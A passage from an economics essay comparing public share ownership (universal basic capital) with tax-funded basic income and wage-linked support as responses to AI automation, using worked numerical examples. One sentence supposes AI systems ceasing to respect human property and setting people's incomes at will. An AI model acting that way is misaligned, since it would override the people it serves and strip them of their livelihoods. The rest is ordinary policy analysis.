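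The tax revenue comes to about $11 a year for each of California's roughly 39 million people. If the state had instead invested this revenue each year at a 5% return, it would have had about $14 billion after 20 years, enough to pay each resident about $15 a year. Even at ten times the rate, the tax would have raised only about $110 a person each year, assuming no company changed its behaviour.

Berggruen and Gardels say revenue would be much higher today, after the growth of generative AI, and that the tax should probably cover building AI models too. But a 1% levy on India's whole digital economy would also raise little, about 203 rupees (a little over $2) per person a year, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Paying people for their own data wouldn't work much better, according to the book, because one person's data adds very little to a system trained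 on millions of people's.

An earlier plan from the Berggruen Institute would have charged companies per user, above a threshold. In *Presumptive Commons Rent Tax AI Dividends*, Vincent explains that he and his co-authors used the number of users as a rough measure of how much a company gains from data. That makes sense for a social network, but it makes less sense for an AI developer, which can train a model on much of the web before it has any users.

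Berggruen and Gardels see a clear risk that companies would leave California. Basing the tax on where customers live, rather than where the company has its offices, would reduce that risk. The National Taxpayers Union also objects, in *Data Dividend Proposals Would Leave Consumers as the Ones Who Pay*, that companies would pass the tax on to consumers. If eBay raised its fees by 1% to cover the tax, its users would be paying for their own dividend.

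This would defeat the purpose of charging companies for data, but the tax needn't be a bad one. A tax that consumers pay is close to what Korinek and Lockwood recommend. The bigger problem is that a baker who advertises online would also pay the tax and pass it on in the price of bread. A general sales tax with refunds for businesses would raise far more money with less distortion, though voters might be less willing to support it than a tax on Big Tech.

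The Berggruen Institute has also suggested that companies give shares to a Californian fund and receive the same tax benefit as for a gift to a university. A company that deducts a $100 gift at the federal rate of 21% saves $21, so other taxpayers would cover about a fifth of the gift's cost.

### Borrowing to buy shares

A government could build a fund much faster by borrowing to buy shares. It would gain if the shares returned more than the debt cost. Suppose the US government borrows $1 trillion at 4.5%, buys shares, and lets both grow for 20 years. If the shares return 7% a year, the fund has about $1.46 trillion left after repaying the debt, or $4,300 a person. If they return 3%, the fund falls short by about $610 billion, or $1,800 a person, and taxpayers have to make up the difference.

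Shares have usually returned more than government debt over long periods, largely because investors expect to be compensated for the greater risk. In a debt-financed fund, taxpayers bear that risk. If a government borrowed $1 trillion to buy shares and their prices soon fell by 40%, the fund would hold $600 billion of shares against $1 trillion of debt. Tax revenue would probably be falling at the same time.

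A government can wait longer than most investors for prices to recover, which is a fair argument for letting it take some of this risk. The argument is strongest for people who own no shares and can't borrow at close to 4.5%. Someone who already has plenty of shares gains little, because the fund gives them more of a risk they could have taken themselves.

Borrowing also doesn't create any new machines. Investors who sell shares to the fund end up, directly or indirectly, holding the new government bonds. If they want a higher interest rate to hold so many, the government has to pay it on other new debt as well. Investors hold more than $30 trillion of federal debt, so a rise of 0.1 percentage points would eventually cost over $30 billion a year. That is more than the $25 billion a $1 trillion fund would earn in the first year from the 2.5-point gain in the good case above.

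Berggruen and Gardels report that advisers to the US children's accounts have discussed a smaller version. The government would lend each child $1,000 interest-free for 18 years. At a return of 5% a year, the child would have about $1,400 left after repayment. But if the government borrowed the $1,000 at 4%, it would owe about $2,030 by then. Taxpayers would therefore provide about $1,030 of the child's $1,400 gain.

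Berggruen and Gardels suggest that California could pay for such loans with revenue bonds, which a government normally repays with income from the project they fund. An interest-free loan returns only the original $1,000, so the state would need another source of money to pay the bondholders' interest.

### Land, spectrum and other public assets

Land is the standard example of something a government can tax without reducing the supply. A plot that earns its owner $5,000 a year in ground rent is worth $100,000 to investors who want a 5% return. If the government takes half the rent every year, the plot's price falls to $50,000. Whoever owns it when the tax is announced bears the whole loss, because later buyers pay the lower price. A land tax is therefore much like a levy that takes half of a company's shares, but unlike that levy, it doesn't discourage people from creating more of the asset.

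Korinek and Lockwood expect such taxes to matter more as capital's share of income grows. They add radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and some unique datasets to the list of assets that may be in fixed supply. Land and energy sites would become especially valuable if they limited how many data centres and robots an economy could run. But they warn against taxing an asset heavily just because its supply looks fixed today. Companies search for new mineral deposits and create new datasets because they expect to profit from them.

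A state could also put assets it owns into a fund. William Larson, an economist at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, valued federal land in the 48 contiguous states at about $1.8 trillion in 2009. That is about $5,300 for each American today, and a yearly payout of 4% would be about $210 each. Much of this land is forest, desert or national park, so the government could get the money only by selling or renting out places that people may want to keep.

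The largest US spectrum auction, which ended in 2021, raised $81 billion. That is about $240 a person, which would provide about $10 a year from a fund that paid out 4% annually. The government already spends most of its income from spectrum and public land, so moving that income into a fund would create a budget shortfall. The government would gain new money only from assets it has been giving away or underpricing, such as land rented to a data centre for less than another bidder would pay.

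### How much income would AI have to produce?

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) examines how productive AI must be before a government could fund a UBI from the income AI generates. The UBI would pay every American adult $12,000 a year and cost about 11% of GDP. Nayebi makes four main assumptions.

- Machines can do 42% of tasks, and AI creates no new tasks or jobs.
- Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.66, so the tasks that people still do remain important.
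- The costs of running AI and complying with regulations use up 60% of AI's income.
- The government gets 14.5% of what is left, about what US companies actually pay in federal corporate tax.

On these assumptions, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as existing automation at the tasks machines can do. Other assumptions about costs put this threshold between 4.8 and 7.6. If the public share were 33% instead of 14.5%, the threshold would fall to 3.2. Further increases would help less and less, and by Nayebi's formula even a public share of 100% would only lower the threshold to about 1.6.

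The 5.6 figure implies an impossible level of AI income. The government gets 14.5% of the 40% that remains after costs, which is 5.8 cents of every dollar that AI earns. To collect 11% of GDP, it would need AI to earn 190% of GDP, but AI's income is part of GDP and can't exceed it, however productive AI becomes. Nayebi's formula still gives a threshold because it doesn't cap AI's share of income. The table shows the same check for the other cases.

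| Public share of AI income after costs | Size of the UBI | Nayebi's threshold | AI income needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 11% of GDP | 5.6 times | 190% of GDP |
| 33% | 11% of GDP | 3.2 times | 83% of GDP |
| 14.5% | 5% of GDP | 3.3 times | 86% of GDP |
| 33% | 5% of GDP | 1.9 times | 38% of GDP |

At a public share of 14.5%, better AI alone would never pay for the larger UBI, which strengthens Nayebi's main conclusion that the public share matters as much as the technology. But this result depends heavily on the 60% deducted for costs. Much of that money goes to chipmakers and power companies, and the government can also tax their profits or own their shares.

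The model also shows that monopoly makes a UBI easier to fund, because a company without competitors earns more for the government to tax. Nayebi doesn't recommend monopoly, since it would raise prices and make people dependent on a few suppliers. A fund of AI shares would create the same conflict, because high prices would benefit its members as owners but hurt them as customers.

The public-share calculation also applies to UBC, because the state can collect its share by owning companies as well as by taxing them. Nayebi cites Singapore, which taxes companies at only 17% but can also spend up to half of the expected long-run return on its reserves. If the US government kept its 14.5% tax and a public fund owned 22% of the companies, together they would receive about 33% of the income.

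The threshold itself doesn't apply to UBC, which promises people a share of the returns rather than a fixed $12,000. UBC could therefore start with any level of AI, though it could pay very little. A broad fund would also earn money from companies that use AI or have nothing to do with it. Nayebi's model leaves out the cost of acquiring the shares. If AI businesses are worth $14 trillion, as Sanders's estimate implies, buying 22% of them would cost about $3.1 trillion, or $9,000 per American.

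## Owning capital compared with taxing it and paying cash

A government can collect the same part of companies' income by taxing it or by owning shares. Transferring shares is therefore worth the trouble only if UBC does something that a UBI funded by a tax on capital income can't.

### The same income by two routes

In the example economy, the top tenth of the population owns 93% of the capital and receives 68% of all income when the labour share is 30%. If the state takes half of everyone's capital and spreads it equally, the top tenth keeps 46.5% of all capital and gets back a tenth of the shared half, or 5%, for a total of 51.5%. Its share of national income falls to about 39% (0.10 × 30 + 0.515 × 70).

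Suppose instead that owners keep all their capital, and the state taxes the income from it at 50% and divides the revenue equally among everyone. The top tenth keeps half of its capital income, which is about 32.5% of national income. It also gets 3.5% from the equal payments and 3% from wages, so its total is again 39%. The two policies give the same result at any other labour share too, as long as the tax rate equals the fraction of capital that the state would spread.

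Existing owners also lose the same amount under either policy. A permanent 50% tax on the income from a share halves its price, just as taking half the ground rent halves the price of land. Citizens' claim on the future tax revenue is worth the other half, but wealth statistics don't count it, so they would still show the top tenth owning 93% of the capital. Similarly, in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), an income tax that funds a UBI hardly changes wealth inequality.

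Company taxes already work a little like ownership. Avi-Yonah reports that Dean Baker describes the US corporate tax as a partnership, in which the government takes 21% of a company's profits and shares its losses by letting the company deduct them from later profits. The government shares losses less reliably than profits, because a company that loses $100 million saves $21 million in tax only if it survives long enough to make $100 million in later profits.

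*A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock* (Saez and Zucman, 2021) proposes a yearly 0.2% tax on large companies' stock, which companies could pay in new shares. If the treasury sold those shares at once and sent everyone the cash, the policy would be a tax-funded UBI, whereas it would be UBC if a fund kept the shares and passed on the dividends. The companies' owners would lose the same amount either way, but under UBC the state would save what it collects.

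### What Growiec and colleagues' model adds

Growiec and colleagues reach the same equivalence in a more general way, by splitting income inequality according to where the income comes from. Without taxes, foreign owners or any link between a person's wages and their wealth, their formula is

income inequality = (capital share)² × V(capital) + (labour share)² × V(work) + (AI share)² × V(AI)

The capital share here covers physical capital, including computing hardware, and the AI share is the part of income that goes to AI software. V is the variance of each kind of income, calculated after dividing each person's income of that kind by the average. Further terms raise the total when the same people have high wages and a lot of capital, which is usually the case.

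If V is 4 for capital and 1 for work, and AI software earns nothing, inequality is 1.00 at a labour share of 60%, 2.05 at 30% and 4.00 at zero. Spreading half of all capital equally halves the distance between each person's holding and the average, which cuts V(capital) from 4 to 1. A 50% tax on capital income, paid out equally, has the same effect on capital income after tax. At a labour share of 30%, either policy reduces inequality from 2.05 to 0.58.

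How much either policy can reduce inequality depends on how far automation goes. As long as some essential tasks need people, differences in skill will cause inequality that neither policy reduces. A large enough UBC scheme could leave capital more evenly distributed than skill. Once AI can do every essential task, inequality depends almost entirely on who owns physical capital or how heavily the state taxes it. Sharing all capital equally would make incomes equal. So would a 100% tax with the proceeds paid out equally, though a few people would still own the machines.

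The table gives the long-run results for each policy. The direction of each result is the same whether AI remains a tool, automates some essential tasks or automates them all.

| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| UBC | Lower | Lower |
| Capital or compute tax that funds a UBI | Unchanged | Lower |
| Robot and compute permits that fund a UBI | Unchanged | Lower |
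| Energy or land tax that funds a UBI | Unchanged | Lower, but the effect is weaker or less certain |
| Consumption tax that funds a UBI | Unchanged | Lower, but the effect is weaker or less certain |
| Tax on AI software that funds a UBI | Unchanged | Unchanged, because software's share of income fades |

Growiec and colleagues therefore favour both UBC and a UBI that is funded by capital taxes and grows with capital income. Both policies redistribute from the owners of hardware, who end up with most of the income. The researchers see a further advantage in UBC because, they say, it is the only policy that can lower the capital share itself before full automation.

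The claim that UBC would lower capital's share of income has little support. In Growiec and colleagues' model, physical capital complements human and AI instructions, so its share falls only if capital becomes more plentiful relative to output. For that to happen, UBC would have to make the country save more. If citizens spent their payouts and the previous owners would have reinvested the money, saving would fall and the capital share would rise. Growiec and colleagues don't explain why saving should increase, and they describe the effect as one of their less robust results.

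They also write that a UBI by itself is neutral for inequality, because adding the same sum to everyone's income leaves the variance unchanged. This is true of incomes in dollars, but their measure divides each income by the average, which the payment raises. If two people with incomes of $20,000 and $100,000 each receive another $12,000, the gap is still $80,000, but the richer person now has 3.5 times as much as the poorer one instead of 5 times. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.33 to 0.28, and the variance under their measure falls by about 30%. In a footnote, they concede only that the Gini would change slightly.

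The mistake makes the choice of tax look more decisive than it is. If the same two people paid for the UBI through a flat 20% tax on all their income, they would have $28,000 and $92,000, and the Gini would fall to 0.27. A UBI would leave inequality unchanged only if everyone paid the same number of dollars towards it. The case for taxing capital in particular is that each dollar of tax reduces inequality more, since rich people get a larger share of their income from capital.

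### Saving and investment

A 50% tax on capital income applies to machines built in future years as well as those that exist now, while a single transfer of shares covers only existing capital.

Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, abolishing a tax on the normal return can make some people better off and no one worse off. The government replaces the revenue by raising the consumption tax, and adjusts the wage tax so that work pays as well as before.

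The reason is that a tax on returns compounds. If someone invests $1,000 at 5%, they have about $4,300 after 30 years, but only $2,100 if the state takes half of each year's return. The tax reduces what they can spend by 2% after one year and by more than half after 30 years, so it rewards people for spending early. The proof depends on everyone being able to borrow freely and on each person's earning power staying constant. Without those assumptions, some people could lose from the change, but a tax on returns would still penalize people for waiting to spend.

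Seizing part of the existing capital once would avoid this problem, but Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical because it looks like expropriation and investors would fear a repeat. They suggest public funds and UBC as ways to get similar results without either drawback. This works if companies volunteer the shares or the state buys them. But an equity levy is itself a tax on existing capital, so it gives investors the same reason to fear another one.

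Keeping the public's share constant is also expensive. A hypothetical country has $100 trillion of capital, which earns 5% and grows by 3% a year.

- With a 50% tax, the state collects $2.5 trillion a year and can pay all of it to citizens, or about $7,400 per person in a country the size of the United States.
- If a fund owns half the capital, it also earns $2.5 trillion. But it has to reinvest $1.5 trillion to keep its half, as the condition for keeping pace requires, so it can pay out only $1 trillion, or about $2,900 each.

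The country needs $3 trillion of new capital a year to grow at that rate, and the tax, though it looks far more generous, leaves private owners with only $2.5 trillion. Even if they spent none of it, someone would have to save another $0.5 trillion out of wages or UBI payments, or growth would slow. Under UBC, the fund does half of the saving. It could avoid saving by taking half of all new private capital without paying for it, but that would discourage investment just as the tax does. UBC therefore discourages investment less than the tax only if citizens accept smaller payments at first.

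### Avoiding the tax

The economist Giacomo Corneo argued in Social Europe (2014) that the weaknesses of capital taxes are a reason for public ownership with an equal dividend. One weakness is avoidance. Growiec and colleagues suspect, though they call this speculative, that a tax would leave more inequality than UBC if owners can hide capital, move it abroad or misstate its value.

Baker's more specific reason to expect this is that a tax on profits depends on a number the company's own accountants produce, after thousands of decisions about matters such as how fast machines lose value. If the government holds shares instead, he writes, clever accounting cannot reduce what the company owes. In his article for the think tank CEPR, he adds that the shares should carry no votes but get the same dividends and buyback terms as other shares. The Washington Post's *How Trump's Sovereign Wealth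 Fund Could Solve a Tax Problem* (2025) describes a similar plan, in which companies issue non-voting shares to a public fund instead of paying corporate income tax.

Equal terms protect the public when the people in charge take their money as shareholders, but they can also take it in other ways. Suppose a founder owns 40% of a company and has it overpay another business of hers by $100. She gains $100 and loses $40 as a shareholder, so she is $60 ahead. If the company first issues new shares that give the government a 21% stake, her own stake falls to 31.6%, and the same overpayment leaves her about $68 ahead. A fund without votes could do little about it short of suing. The tax office would also lose money, because the inflated bill reduces taxable profit. Ownership is therefore no worse than a tax here, but it is open to avoidance, although Baker implies otherwise.

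If a company moves abroad, existing shares in it keep paying, which is an advantage over a tax on domestic profits. But a founder who knows about the rule can set up the next company in another country from the start. Growiec and colleagues mention Garman's proposal to base each company's contribution to a UBC fund on its domestic sales. That would also reach foreign companies, but a government can just as easily base an ordinary tax on domestic sales.

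### Market risk and insurance

Korinek and Lockwood argue that equity can insure people against uncertainty about how far AI will advance. If AI development stalls, the shares earn modest returns, but most people still have their wages. If AI transforms the economy, the returns are likely to rise just as wages and the taxes governments collect on them shrink as a share of income.

Suppose national income is 100 and capital gets 40 of it. AI then triples national income and raises the capital share to 70%, so capital gets 210. A stake in a tenth of all capital would pay 4 at first and 21 afterwards. A fixed UBI of 4 would not rise, but a UBI funded by a 10% tax on capital income would also go from 4 to 21. The insurance comes from tying the payment to capital income, and a tax can do that as well as ownership can.

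If capital income dropped by a third in a recession, a payment tied to it would shrink from $12,000 to $8,000, whether it came from dividends or a tax. A fixed UBI would stay at $12,000, but it would shift the risk from citizens to taxpayers, because the US government would have to cover a shortfall of about $1.4 trillion by borrowing or raising other taxes.

Owning shares carries a risk that taxing profits doesn't, because share prices can change a lot even when profits are steady. Baker, who thinks AI shares are in a bubble, puts the value of the US stock market at close to 40 times yearly earnings, more than twice the long-term average. If that ratio halved while profits stayed the same, a fund that pays out 4% of its value would eventually have to halve its payments, but revenue from a tax on profits wouldn't change.

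Taking some of this risk can still be worthwhile for people who own no shares. *Progressive Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Corneo, 2022) models a country where some people spend everything they earn. The government borrows to set up a fund that buys shares from around the world and pays everyone a dividend. In this model, the best size for the fund is always greater than zero.

Buying AI shares as insurance also costs money. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents mostly wrote to Chen's specification, models investors who buy AI shares to protect themselves against a sudden leap in AI. The leap raises total consumption by 50% but cuts ordinary households' consumption by 25%. If it has a 1% chance of happening each year, and no chance of causing extinction, AI shares cost about 26 times their yearly dividend and other shares about 13 times. Until the leap happened, a government that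 bought AI shares would therefore earn about half as much dividend income as it would from spending the same money on other shares. A law that taxes AI profits if they ever appear would not require the government to give up this income in advance.

After a very large leap, even a badly run tax would be enough to protect ordinary households. In another of Chen's examples, total consumption grows tenfold but ordinary households' consumption halves. A 30% tax on the consumption of AI's owners, with about a quarter of the revenue wasted, would leave ordinary households consuming 3.5 times as much as before the leap. Taxing and paying cash is therefore a serious alternative to equity as insurance, provided the government is still able and willing to collect the tax.

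### Would ownership last longer than a promise?

The loss of political leverage that Trammell and Ho describe is also a reason to doubt that tax-funded payments would last. Literacy and city life helped workers to organise and strike, but if machines did all the work, workers could no longer strike and the payments would depend on the continued cooperation of the wealthy. Today, if one rich person evades taxes, the others in effect organise against that person, because their taxes fund the legal system that collects the money owed.

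In theory, charity could support everyone in the same way, if robot owners refused to deal with any owner who didn't give money to the rest of the population. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on this, since a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end it. A UBI is more secure than charity, but they can see why people would want a stronger guarantee.

Their reply, that rich countries already support many people who don't work, is most convincing when applied to people with lifelong disabilities, some of whom have never had a job. But they are a small minority, and the taxpayers who support them know that they or their children could become disabled too. In a fully automated economy, nearly everyone would receive payments funded by a few owners, who would control the money and the machines even though the recipients had most of the votes.

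Shares would put recipients in a stronger position than cash benefits only if the state protected shares better. In the United States it probably would. The Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no property right to their Social Security benefits, so Congress can cut them. Shares in a citizen's own name would be property under the Fifth Amendment, and the government couldn't take them without paying the owner. A dividend from a pooled fund would be closer to a benefit, because the citizen would own no particular asset.

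Governments in other countries have taken assets from accounts held in people's own names. In 2008 Argentina's government took over private pension accounts worth more than $20 billion and gave their holders claims on the state pension instead. In 2014 Poland moved about half of the assets in its private pension funds, mostly government bonds, into the state system. Both governments were short of money, and the accounts held a large sum they could take. A UBI doesn't build up a sum that a government could seize, though a government can stop the payments.

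Lukyanov and Ly (2026), in *Taxing Capital to Protect It*, study a government that may seize private returns after people have invested. An honest government always keeps to the announced tax, while an opportunistic one seizes what is left after tax if that is worth more than its reputation. In a simplified example, a project earns $100 and an opportunistic government values its reputation at $70. If the tax is $20, it seizes the remaining $80, but if the tax is $40, it leaves the investor the remaining $60. An investor who sees a 60% chance that the government is honest therefore expects to keep $48 under the $20 tax and $60 under the $40 tax.

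So a higher capital tax can make private property safer. In the full model, shifting taxes from wages to capital makes seizure less likely as long as the wage tax isn't already too high. It raises investment only if the extra safety outweighs the extra tax. The result depends on the opportunist being unable to seize tax revenue once the state has collected it. A UBI that people have already received is similarly hard to take back, while a public fund's shares would be at risk of seizure for decades.

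Citizens' shares might be safest if they were ordinary shares, since a government that cancelled them would alarm every other investor. Rich shareholders would then have a reason to defend everyone's property. But Growiec and colleagues want to ban citizens from selling their shares, to keep ownership widely spread. This would create a special class of shares, which a government could more easily cancel without frightening other investors.

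Neither shares nor tax laws would protect people's incomes if AI systems stopped respecting human property. Growiec and colleagues point out that AI could then set those incomes at will, possibly at zero.

### Control without dividends, and dividends without control

A government can separate the income a share provides from the control it gives. Baker's non-voting shares would bring in money without letting President Trump run Anthropic or OpenAI. Avi-Yonah prefers a golden share, which gives a government control rights over a company. Britain used such shares when it privatised its utilities, and the US government has one in US Steel.

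A government could tax capital, pay the money out as a UBI and hold golden shares in the leading AI companies. It would have the same income as a public fund and more control than an ordinary shareholder. It would also have conflicts of interest, because it would control companies that it taxes and regulates. So wanting public control isn't by itself a reason for UBC.

Individual ownership could still give people a power they can use without going through the government. Small shareholders rarely use their votes to much effect, but Trammell and Ho note that the rules could change, for example to let minority shareholders veto certain changes to company policy. The citizen shareholders of a robot maker might then be able to block a plan to sell armed robots to their own government. A UBI gives people no such veto, and a golden share would leave the decision to the government that wants the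 robots.

### Why not let people buy their own?

Even if owning capital makes people more secure, the state needn't provide it. Trammell and Ho point out that people could use a UBI to buy bonds, voting shares or a family farm, or could buy no capital and trust that the next payment will arrive. Someone who received $12,000 a year and invested a quarter of it at 5% would have about $200,000 after 30 years. But a person with no other income would struggle to save $3,000 out of $12,000, so the people who most need the security would have the most trouble buying capital.

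Trammell and Ho's weakest reason for providing capital anyway is that people may save too little or invest badly, since that would also justify paying much of the UBI into a savings account that people could opt out of. A stronger reason in the case of AI is that the state can buy assets that small savers can't. In Chen's model, households can't insure themselves fully because founders and early investors hold much of the AI industry privately, and some of the companies that will matter haven't been founded. A public fund could buy shares in private companies or receive them through a levy, but it couldn't buy shares in companies that don't exist yet.

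The strongest reason to give people capital instead of cash is that wide ownership protects other people too, which would be true even if everyone were a careful investor with access to every company. Trammell and Ho worry that, in a world of self-replicating autonomous drones, the richest people could easily turn their wealth into political power. They compare wide ownership of capital to widespread gun ownership, which the American founders argued protects neighbours as well as owners. Someone who spends $1,000 on shares gets all of the dividends but only a tiny part of the protection, because the whole country shares it. People would therefore buy too little capital if left to themselves.

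This protection may require much more redistribution than providing a decent income does. In the example economy, the top tenth still owns 51.5% of all capital after the state has spread half of it equally. If its members voted their shares together, they could outvote everyone else.

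## Comparison with wage subsidies and other support tied to work

A public fund large enough to matter would take decades to build. Someone whose job disappears this year needs help sooner, and governments already have programmes for that. Most are labour-linked transfers, meaning that eligibility or the amount paid depends on current or past employment.

### How the main programmes work

- **Earned-income tax credits** top up low pay. Schanzenbach and Strain (2020), in *Employment Effects of the Earned Income Tax Credit*, describe the US version, the EITC. In 2020 it gave a single parent with one child about 34 cents for each dollar earned, up to $3,584. The credit stayed at that level until earnings passed $19,330, and then shrank by about 16 cents per extra dollar. The money arrives the following year, after the parent files a tax return.
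- **Wage insurance** helps people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. A US programme for workers aged 50 or over who lost jobs to foreign trade paid up to half the difference for up to two years. Someone who went from $45,000 to $37,000 could get $4,000 a year.
- **Retention subsidies** pay companies to keep staff. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework it published in June, suggests multi-year tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move workers into substantially different roles. The government can't easily tell which jobs were really at risk, so it would pay for some that were safe.
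- **Unemployment insurance** replaces part of a lost wage, for up to 26 weeks in most US states. Proposals described by the think tank Brookings include more generous payments for white-collar workers, whose higher pay is harder to replace.
- **Pensions built from wages**, such as US Social Security or Australian superannuation, pay people according to their past work.
- **Employee share ownership** gives staff part of their own company's shares or profits.
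- **Job guarantees** offer public work to anyone who wants it. A 2005 Indian law promised each rural household 100 days of paid work a year.

Employee ownership is the most similar to UBC, but it covers fewer people as companies automate jobs. Say a company shares 10% of its $100 million profit among 1,000 workers, who get $10,000 each. It then automates 900 of the jobs, and its profit rises to $150 million. The remaining 100 workers get $150,000 each, and the other 900 get nothing unless they kept shares. Employee owners also risk losing their pay and savings together if the company fails.

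### Fewer people qualify, and payroll taxes raise less

Automation can weaken these programmes by cutting the number of people who qualify. A parent with no earnings gets no EITC, so spending on the credit falls as more families need help. Unemployment insurance runs out. An American generally needs ten years of work to earn a Social Security retirement pension, so someone who reached adulthood after most jobs had gone might never get one.

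Automation can also shrink the funding for these programmes, because many of them rely on payroll taxes. The table shows the tax rate needed to fund a transfer that costs 10% of national income.

| Labour share | Cost as a share of all wages | Cost as a share of all capital income |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 25% |
| 30% | 33% | 14% |
| 10% | 100% | 11% |

If labour's share of national income fell to 10%, a tax on wages would have to take every dollar earned to raise 10% of national income, and nobody would work if they kept none of their pay. A 10% tax on all income, from both work and capital, would raise the same amount at any labour share.

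Paying for the EITC out of capital taxes would solve the funding problem, but a parent without a job would still get nothing. Everyone would qualify for a UBI funded by payroll taxes, but the money would run out.

The funding problem could appear long before most jobs are gone. In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario for the European Union, government deficits widen by nearly 1% of GDP even though output grows. The scenario assumes that tax rates stay the same and public services keep up with demand. Deficits grow more than three times as much in Slovakia and Greece as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands, mainly because the gap between labour and capital taxes differs across countries.

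Governments could more than make up for this by tying benefits to wages or prices instead of national income, but the people who rely on those benefits would fall behind. If national income doubled while the labour share fell from 60% to 30%, total wages would stay the same, so a benefit tied to wages wouldn't rise.

### The case for work-linked support today

Most people who want a job still have one. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, had not yet seen a significant effect of AI on the US labour market.

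A tax credit can give low earners far more than an equal payment to everyone that costs the same. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) cost $66.4 billion in 2017 and went to about one in six tax returns. Split equally among 340 million Americans, that money would come to $195 each, or about $590 for a single mother and her two children. Such families who claimed the EITC in 2020 received about $3,850 on average. A public fund that paid out 4% a year would need about $1.7 trillion to match what the EITC paid in 2017.

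Part of this saving is only a difference in accounting. A government could pay everyone the same amount and recover it from better-off people through higher taxes. The EITC has a similar effect because the credit shrinks as people earn more, but that reduction isn't counted as a tax. The real saving comes from paying nothing to people without earnings, including those automation would hurt most.

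Work-linked programmes can usually start sooner than a fund, but some still start slowly. Anthropic points out that many states' unemployment systems were overwhelmed during the pandemic, took months to set up emergency payments and sent billions of dollars to the wrong people. The US wage insurance programme stopped accepting newly laid-off groups of workers in 2022 because Congress let it lapse.

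That programme provided some of the best evidence that work-linked support can help people who lose their jobs. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) describes a study by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive that compared workers just over the eligibility age of 50 with workers just under it. The data covered 76,500 people who left about 1,000 companies. Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference was gone after four. Over those four years they earned about $18,000 more, or 26%, excluding the insurance payments.

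Other programmes might also treat people differently from age 50, so NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) makes the same comparison among workers whose applications the government had turned down. Workers eligible for wage insurance spent nearly four months less out of work in total. The government gained money overall because it paid less unemployment insurance and collected more tax.

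The results might be worse in a larger programme. Hyman and his colleagues warn that employers could offer lower wages if they knew the government would make up part of the loss. If jobs were scarce, an insured worker who found one quickly might also take it from somebody else. That effect would not be visible in a comparison of people aged 49 and 51. Anthropic, which recommends wage insurance, notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

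### Do tax credits bring people into work?

Economists long agreed that the EITC draws single mothers into work. Most studies compare how employment changes among single women with and without children when the government raises the credit, since mothers gain far more from it. Schanzenbach and Strain cite one study that found employment rose 2.8 percentage points after the 1986 expansion, and another that found a rise of 7.2 points for the expansions of 1986, 1990 and 1993 together.

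*The EITC and the Extensive Margin* (Kleven, 2019) challenged the consensus that the earned income tax credit (EITC) raises employment. It examined every federal and state reform of the credit since 1975, producing about 500 estimates with different samples, comparison groups and controls. Apart from those for the 1993 federal expansion, the estimated effects on employment were spread evenly around zero.

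In the late 1960s, single mothers were about 14 percentage points less likely than other single women to work or look for work, and the gap was about the same in the early 1990s. After 1993, it closed in about five years. But the economy was booming during those years, and first the states and then Congress were putting time limits and work requirements on cash welfare.

Kleven uses family size to separate these causes. The 1993 expansion was the same for mothers of three or more children as for mothers of two, so the credit alone should have affected both groups about equally. Instead, employment rose by about 15 percentage points for mothers of two, 20 for mothers of three and almost 30 for mothers of four or more. Larger families had depended more on welfare, so this pattern fits welfare reform better than it fits the credit.

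Schanzenbach and Strain disagree with Kleven. They look only at women with a high-school diploma or less, because better-educated women often earn too much to claim the credit. They also count anyone who worked at any point in the year, whereas Kleven mainly counts those who worked in a given week, and they allow booms and recessions to affect mothers differently from other women. They find that raising the maximum credit by $1,000 is associated with a rise of 3.0 to 3.3 percentage points in employment among unmarried mothers, and that four of the five federal expansions increased employment.

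The two sides even disagree about the states that hadn't changed their welfare rules before 1996. Schanzenbach and Strain find that employment rose strongly there after the credit's 1993 expansion, while Kleven finds no significant rise once he allows for the business cycle. They think his method removes much of the credit's true effect from the estimate. He replies that their estimates are outliers and imply that mothers respond to money more strongly than is plausible.

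Randomised trials support Kleven, though they tested a similar credit on a different group, low-paid workers without dependent children. The credit, called Paycheck Plus, raised employment modestly in New York, but not in the first year, and had no significant effect in Atlanta. Responses may be weak partly because many people don't know about the credit. In a 2002 survey, only 58% of low-income families had heard of the EITC.

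The credit may have larger effects over a whole career. Kuka and Shenhav (2024), in *Long-Run Effects of Incentivizing Work after Childbirth*, compared single mothers who could get the larger 1993 credit right after their first birth with those who had to wait three to six years. Ten to nineteen years after the birth, the first group had 0.62 more years of work experience, and those with jobs earned 4.2% more. Welfare reform took effect in the same years, so it may explain part of this difference too.

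A large, immediate effect of the Earned Income Tax Credit on employment now looks doubtful. The credit still raises the incomes of low-paid workers even if it changes nobody's decision to work. But the less it encourages work, the weaker the reason for excluding people with no earnings.

### Why companies might automate too much

Another argument for linking policy to jobs is that companies may cut too many, because other companies bear most of the resulting loss in sales. Faivre and Cen cite this as an argument for taxing AI, and *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models it.

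If a task costs $100 in wages, their example values imply that AI can do it for $30, so replacing the worker saves $70. The worker recovers $30 of the lost wage from another job or from benefits, and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses $35 in sales. If it has ten equal companies, the one that laid off the worker bears only $3.50 of that loss and still gains $66.50.

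Each further task is harder to hand over to AI. A company keeps automating until the cost of fitting AI into the next task reaches $66.50, although the ten companies together would make the most profit if they all stopped at $35. Holding back alone doesn't help a company, because it still loses sales when its rivals lay people off. A monopolist would bear the whole $35 in lost sales itself, so it would stop at the most profitable point.

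The table shows where companies would stop under different policies, calculated from the formulas of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas.

| Policy | Each company stops when the extra cost reaches | Best stopping point for all ten | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $66.50 | $35.00 | $31.50 |
| UBI | $66.50 | $35.00 | $31.50 |
| Tax on profits | $66.50 | $35.00 | $31.50 |
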